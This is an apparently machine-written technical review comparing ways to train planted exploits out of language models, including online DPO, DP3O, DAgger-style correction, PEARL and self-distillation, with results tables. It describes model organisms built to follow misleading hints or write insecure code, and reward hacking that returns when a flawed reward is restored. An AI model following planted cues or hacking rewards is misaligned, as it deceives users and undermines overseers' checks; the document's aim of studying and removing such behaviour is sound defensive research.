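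If their explanation is right, online DPO should have no advantage when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. They tested this first by limiting summaries to two words, and online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. They then scored summaries by how many words each shared, in order, with a hidden human summary. Judging required knowing that hidden summary, and online DPO scored 0.352 against 0.354 for offline DPO. The researchers also found evidence against five other explanations, including that on-policy samples have special value, but they don't claim to have ruled any of them out.

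In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) measured how much of the advantage of sampling from the current model developers can get without new samples. They compared an explicit preference model, which is a separate reward model, with the implicit one defined by DPO's log-probabilities, fitting both to the same data from the same starting checkpoint. The explicit model estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately and was better at picking the best and worst of several responses.

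They then used the explicit model to improve offline DPO. Standard DPO treats every chosen response as certain to be better. Their method, DP3O, replaces this certainty with a mixture of the recorded label and the explicit model's estimated probability:

$$\text{target} = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{p}(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the explicit model's estimate, and $\alpha = 1$ gives standard DPO. The gradient is proportional to the target minus $\sigma(\beta m)$, so training stops widening the margin once the model's implied preference matches the target.

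| Method, on Pythia 2.8B | Average win rate | After flipping 30% of labels | After flipping 45% of labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

With accurate labels, DP3O closed half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO without generating any responses. It worked less well when an implicit preference model supplied the probabilities, which supports the idea that the gain comes from the explicit model. Resampling can worsen the effects of a bad judge's errors. With 45% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO fell far below offline DPO because each round trained on the labels of an almost useless judge.

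However, the judge cannot explain the whole online advantage, because fresh samples help even when the judge is the same. In the summarisation experiment by Kim, Yun and colleagues, the same reward model labelled the fixed and the fresh responses, and training on the fresh ones still worked better. In the mathematics experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, a program checked the answers for both online and offline DPO, and online DPO scored 5 points higher on Math500.

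The judge would probably help less in a cleanup where developers know the correct answers, because they don't need to learn a preference model. Zhang, Zhou and Cai's analysis predicts that soft labels do not reduce noise when one response is certain to win every comparison, as a correct answer should against an exploit. If the responses are single letters, judging them is also about as hard as writing them, as with the two-word summaries.

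Sampling from the current model could still help with removing learned exploits. The closest comparison is mathematics, where the correct answers are known and the responses contain reasoning. But Llama-3.1 already solved 47% of the Math500 problems before training, while a model that exploits almost every time would produce many rejected responses and hardly any chosen ones.

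## How can a model's own failures be put into its training data?

Developers can put a model's failures into its training data in four main ways. They can sample new responses and pair bad ones with better ones, have an expert correct the model partway through a mistake, restart the model in the middle of exploits it wrote earlier, or have a teacher score the text it generates. Restarting from earlier exploits has produced the best results so far on planted exploits, but those experiments did not include DPO.

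### Online and iterative DPO

In online DPO, the current model writes two responses to each prompt, a judge picks the better one, and training applies the DPO loss to the pair. The updated model then writes the next responses. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, introduced this procedure with a language model as the judge, since having people judge new responses at every step would cost too much. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the loss, which in the notation used earlier is

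$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{online}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\,(y_c, y_r) \sim \pi_{\theta^-}}\left[\log \sigma(\beta m)\right]$$

This loss differs from the offline loss only in where the responses come from. Both responses in each pair come from $\pi_{\theta^-}$, the current model with its parameters held fixed, so the gradient doesn't account for how an update changes the responses the model will write.

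Iterative DPO follows the same steps in rounds, with more prompts at a time. In each round, Kim, Bai and colleagues generated 16 responses per prompt and used the one with the highest reward-model score as the chosen response.

Generating and scoring all these responses takes a lot of computation. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues cut the total about threefold by selecting prompts first, rather than generating responses for all of them. They favour prompts whose pairs should produce a large gradient, because a small gradient suggests that the model has already learned the preference.

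Online DPO works poorly when the model exploits almost every time, because in most pairs the judge has to choose between two exploits. At an exploit rate of 99%, this happens in 98% of pairs. If the two responses are identical, as they usually would be when each is a single letter, the two halves of the gradient cancel and the pair does not change the model. If they differ, DPO trains the model to prefer one wording of the exploit over another.

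This can make the exploit slightly more common. In the earlier example with three responses, suppose the judge compares the two exploits and prefers "The answer is argon" to "C" because it is a full sentence. Raising the longer exploit's score by 3 and lowering the shorter one's by 3 increases the longer one's probability from 9% to 97% and reduces the correct answer's from 1% to about 0.5%.

Sampling more responses helps a little, as it does with GRPO. Having the judge give scores also helps, because developers can then discard pairs in which the responses are equally bad. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) replaces the judge's binary choices with scores, although its aim is general alignment.

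Discarding these pairs prevents harm, but it also removes the prompts on which the exploit is strongest. To train on those prompts, developers need chosen responses from another source. They could use correct answers from a dataset, but the model might then learn to recognise the dataset's style, as Wang, Chen and colleagues suspected in their safety experiments.

Developers who know the cue could instead delete it from the prompt, sample an answer, and put the cue back for training. The hint-following version of Qwen3-4B that He and colleagues built still answered nearly half of the questions correctly without a hint, so it could often supply chosen responses in its own style. None of the experiments described here tried this. Developers should probably also delete the cue from the judge's prompt, since a language model judge may follow a misleading hint itself.

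### Correcting a learner where it goes wrong

Imitation learning, where a system learns to copy an expert's actions, had a similar problem long before DPO. A learner trained only on situations that the expert reached has no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. If it errs with probability $\epsilon$ in those situations, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations where it makes more (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*).

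In one cited example, a system predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one and errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item. Over 100 steps, it would make one mistake on average with correct inputs, but about 29 when it has to use its own predictions.

Their solution, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects training examples from the situations the learner reaches:

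1. The learner acts, and the program records each situation it reaches.
2. The expert labels every recorded situation with the correct action.
3. The program adds these examples to all the earlier ones.
4. Training fits a new learner to the whole collection, and the cycle repeats.

The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's job as deciding whether the learner acted correctly and, if not, what the learner should have done. In early rounds the expert can also take some of the actions, because a poor learner reaches many situations that a better one would avoid.

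Ross and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds and data, DAgger finds a policy $\pi$ whose total cost $J$ satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy achieves on the situations collected. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover quickly, the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ itself grows with $T$ and the advantage disappears.

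For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. To remove an exploit with a method based on DAgger, we would let the model begin the exploit, stop the model partway, and train it on an expert's continuation to the correct answer. The expert could be a person or a stronger model. This training uses the SFT loss, so it doesn't need a rejected response or a good response from the exploiting model.

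Putting a model's own failures into its training data would add nothing if its responses were single letters, because the model would only ever face the prompt, which ordinary SFT already covers. If the responses in the five-method study were single letters, this may be part of why SFT did so well there.

### How PEARL restarts the model from its old exploits

He et al. adapted this idea to reinforcement learning. Their method, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), adds extra starting points to GRPO. Ordinary GRPO always starts from the prompt, so once the model mostly behaves well, training rarely reaches the middle of an exploit. Later training could still push the model into that situation, and it would have had little practice at recovering.

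PEARL works as follows:

1. Before cleanup, the exploiting model writes 50 responses to each prompt, and a judge keeps those that contain the exploit.
2. Developers can then run one pass of SFT on correct responses, but this stage is optional.
3. At each step of reinforcement learning, the program cuts saved exploits at random depths. The current model continues from the cut text and, separately, answers the plain prompt.
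4. The model writes several continuations from each starting point, and the reward scores only the new text.

PEARL maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,p) \sim \mathcal{C}(x),\; y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x,p)}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x,p)}\, A_{(x,p)}(y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

$p$ is the cut text, which is empty for the plain prompt, and $\mathcal{C}(x)$ is the set of starting points for prompt $x$. The continuation $y$ comes from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the model just before the update. The advantage $A$ compares each continuation only with others from the same starting point, so easy starting points don't outweigh hard ones. The gradient comes only from the continuation, so PEARL doesn't train the model to write the saved exploit. In the hint-following experiments, $\beta$ was zero.

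PEARL combines off-policy beginnings, generated by the model before cleanup, with on-policy continuations from the current model. It saves the old exploits, so they remain available after the current model stops producing them, unlike in purely on-policy training.

### How much PEARL removed

The researchers tested PEARL on the two kinds of model organism described earlier, one that follows planted hints and one trained on insecure code. To build the hint-following organism, they took reasoning that GPT-5 had written for each question and inserted, partway through, sentences in which the model notices the hint and decides to follow it. The original reasoning then continues, but the last line gives the planted answer. The exploit thus spans many tokens, and a random cut can fall before or after the decision to follow the hint.

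For cleanup, they used 1,000 questions with hints and rewarded correct answers with +1 and planted answers with −1. Prefix-SFT, one of their comparison methods, also starts from truncated exploits. It adds a fixed sentence rejecting the earlier text, then a correct written solution, and trains the model with SFT on the added text. This comparison tests whether the new starting points are enough without reinforcement learning. The table shows each method's average over three seeds, with accuracy measured on questions with a misleading hint.

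| Model or method | GPT-OSS-20B exploit rate | GPT-OSS-20B accuracy | Qwen3-4B exploit rate | Qwen3-4B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 43.0% | 19.8% | 42.9% |
| Organism | 70.3% | 14.0% | 71.9% | 9.7% |
| SFT | 5.9% | 51.1% | 3.9% | 45.6% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 48.5% | 4.7% | 44.8% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 50.8% | 74.8% | 1.3% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 7.2% | 48.6% | 1.3% | 41.6% |
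| PEARL | 2.0% | 55.4% | 1.6% | 48.1% |

PEARL had the highest accuracy on both models and the lowest exploit rate on GPT-OSS-20B. On Qwen3-4B, GRPO after SFT had a slightly lower exploit rate, but its accuracy on questions without hints was 9 points lower than PEARL's. Prefix-SFT did no better than ordinary SFT here, so starting from truncated exploits was not enough by itself. PEARL's benefit seems to depend on having the current model write the continuations and rewarding it for recovering.

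GRPO alone failed on Qwen3-4B, but PEARL succeeded without an SFT stage. The researchers suggest that the cut exploits gave PEARL a learning signal when responses to the plain prompt were too alike. The gap could also come partly from how the two methods treated wrong answers other than the planted ones. PEARL dropped them, while GRPO gave them a reward of −0.2, compared with −1 for planted answers, so training could reinforce a different mistake.

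PEARL also generated more text than GRPO. It sampled four continuations from each of three starting points, for 12 samples per prompt, while GRPO used four. PEARL used about 11,500 samples over the whole run, while saving the original exploits took 50,000. Developers could probably use far fewer than 50,000 for an exploit that appears in 70% of responses.

For the insecure-code organism, the reward was GPT-4o-mini's score for how well a response agreed with human values. The researchers counted responses below a fixed score as harmful. PEARL lowered the rate of harmful answers to 0.13%, and GRPO's rate was higher by only about one answer in 800. Starting with SFT raised the rates on this organism to 3.2% for GRPO and 1.0% for PEARL.

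### How long the removal lasted

The differences were larger when the researchers retrained the cleaned models on the original bad examples. The table shows results for GPT-OSS-20B. For the insecure-code model organism, GRPO and PEARL had started with SFT.

| Method | Exploit rate after cleanup | After 2,000 hint-following examples | Harmful answers after cleanup | After 18,000 insecure-code examples |
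|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 35.5% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 35.4% | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

PEARL's effect lasted longest on both organisms. On the hint-following organism, its exploit rate rose by about 20 points, compared with 27 to 30 for the other methods, so its lead was not due only to a lower starting rate. On the insecure-code organism, PEARL's rate barely changed. The original GPT-OSS-20B, which had never been cleaned up, gave harmful answers 26.5% of the time after the same training.

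Extra sampling explains only part of PEARL's durability. In a separate comparison on the insecure-code organism, after 18,000 insecure-code examples, GRPO's rate was 3.2% with 8 samples per prompt and 1.5% with 24, while PEARL's was 0.12% with 24. The researchers do not report a comparison with equal sample counts for the hint-following organism.

SFT's fix lasted longer than PEARL's in one case. On the hint-following Qwen3-4B, both had an exploit rate of about 7.5% after 500 bad examples, but after 2,000, SFT's rate was much lower than PEARL's. The researchers attribute this to SFT's training data, which targeted the cue directly. PEARL's clearest advantage therefore came when the fault had no single cue for SFT to target.

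Training on 6,000 unrelated mathematics and coding solutions brought back less of the exploit. On GPT-OSS-20B, the exploit rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1% after SFT cleanup, and from 2.0% to 4.1% after PEARL. On Qwen3-4B, the same training lowered the exploit rate of the failed GRPO run from 74.8% to 5.2%. Unrelated data removed almost as much of this exploit as targeted cleanup did, so the exploit was evidently fragile and the GPT-OSS-20B results are more informative.

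An exploit can also return quickly after on-policy training. In an experiment by Beigi and colleagues, hacking fell to 3% after 80 steps with a correct reward. When they restored the flawed reward, hacking reached 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original model.

He and colleagues did not test DPO in any of these experiments. A DPO version of PEARL would be simple to build by sampling several continuations of an exploit cut off partway, then pairing one that recovers with one that carries on exploiting. Both responses would begin the same way, so the loss would act from the point where they diverge. The rejected continuation would also come from the current model. DPO would still have to close the log-probability gap between the two, and it would have no pair to train on if every continuation exploited.

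### Having a teacher score the model's own text

On-policy distillation replaces the judge with a teacher model. The model in training, called the student, writes a response. At each position in the response, the teacher computes a probability for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes a common use of this method in recent large models, including DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Developers train a separate teacher for each domain and then distil all the teachers into one final model.

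The natural teacher for removing an exploit is the model from before it learned the exploit. The student would then learn from this teacher in the middle of the student's own exploits. But if the teacher also follows cues, the student will learn to follow them too. The original GPT-OSS-20B already followed most cues in the five-method study, so it would have been a poor teacher.

SFT on another model's outputs can remove a fault from the student model but also damage its abilities. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* reports that adding some of the faulty model's own outputs to the training data gave a better balance between removing the behaviour and preserving abilities. However, according to the post, these outputs could pass the fault back to the student, even when they look harmless.

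In self-distillation, the student and the teacher are the same model with different prompts. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, add an example of a good response, called a demonstration, to the teacher's prompt. For the question about the atmosphere, the teacher's prompt would contain the question, the misleading tag and a worked answer ending in nitrogen. The student's prompt would contain only the question and the tag. The basic loss is

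$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, c)}\right]$$

where $c$ is the demonstration. Shenfeld and colleagues show that minimising this is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward $\log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$. As *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) explains, a response earns a positive reward if the demonstration makes it more probable. Developers therefore need a demonstration for each prompt, but no judge or reward model.

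In tests by Shenfeld and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right software tool for 42% of requests without a demonstration and 100% with one, so it could teach itself a lot. Training on the student's own samples also worked better than training on a fixed set of the teacher's outputs. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports the same advantage for a related method that uses feedback instead of demonstrations. Shenfeld and colleagues' method needed only one sample per prompt but took about four times as long as SFT.

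Self-distillation can still produce a gradient when every sample is the exploit, because the teacher gives a probability for every possible token, including those the student did not choose. The size of the gradient depends on the form of the loss. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the student gives the exploit a probability of 0.999 while the teacher gives it 0.1. With the loss above, the reverse KL divergence, the gradient with respect to the exploit's score is about 0.009. The forward KL divergence, which swaps the two models in the formula, gives about 0.9, a hundred times as much. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the forward version worked best in practice, although their theory supports the reverse one.

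A teacher that still exploits provides little signal with either form. If the teacher gives the exploit a probability of 0.99 despite the demonstration, the forward gradient also falls to about 0.009. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models this dependence by splitting the teacher's probability between old and new behaviour and letting the demonstration shift the split. Developers who know the cue could make the teacher less likely to exploit by deleting the cue from its prompt.

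### Which method is SDFT?

The SDFT in the five-method study is most likely Shenfeld and colleagues' method. The study does not define the abbreviation, but it attributes SDFT's poor results to a weak teacher signal, which fits a method where the model teaches itself from demonstrations. Other 2026 papers use the abbreviation this way.

An older method with the same name, from *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), has a model rewrite the training data in its own words before it is fine-tuned on that data. It doesn't use a teacher to score the student's samples, so "weak teacher signal" would be an odd description of its failure.

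Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation did worse than SFT on a 3-billion-parameter model, which was not good enough at learning from demonstrations. Self-distillation beat SFT by 4 points at 7 billion parameters and by 7 points at 14 billion. The small models in the five-method study have 3 and 4 billion parameters, so weak teachers are a plausible explanation for the results there. Size alone does not explain those results, though, because self-distillation worked better on the smaller of the two. The researchers could have checked whether the teachers were weak by measuring how often each organism still exploited with a demonstration in its prompt, but they do not report this.

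### What each method needs

| Method | Source of the correction | Sampling | Good responses needed from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | A judge that compares responses | At least two per prompt at each update | Yes, unless developers supply the chosen responses |
| DAgger-style correction | An expert who can continue from a flawed beginning | At least one per prompt in each round | None |
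| PEARL | A judge to find exploits and a reward for recovery | 12 to 24 per prompt, plus 50 saved in advance | Some, from at least some starting points |
| Self-distillation | A demonstration for each prompt | One per prompt | Only when the prompt includes a demonstration |

When the model exploits almost every time and developers already have correct answers, DAgger-style correction and self-distillation have an advantage, because the student doesn't need to find a good response by sampling. Online DPO and PEARL are more useful when developers can recognise a good response but would struggle to write one.

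None of these methods strictly needs a known trigger, but the training prompts must make the exploit appear. For the insecure-code organism, He and colleagues used 500 general safety prompts, and 96% of the prompts produced at least one clearly harmful response in 50 attempts. An exploit that appeared in 1% of responses would show up at least once in only about 39% of sets of 50 responses. If it depended on a cue that none of the prompts contained, it might not appear at all.

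Developers also have to recognise the exploit when it appears. He and colleagues acknowledge that PEARL depends on a judge to choose which responses to save, and that the judge may be less reliable when the behaviour is subtle. The exploits they saved also all came from a single model organism, so they covered only the kinds of failure that model produced.
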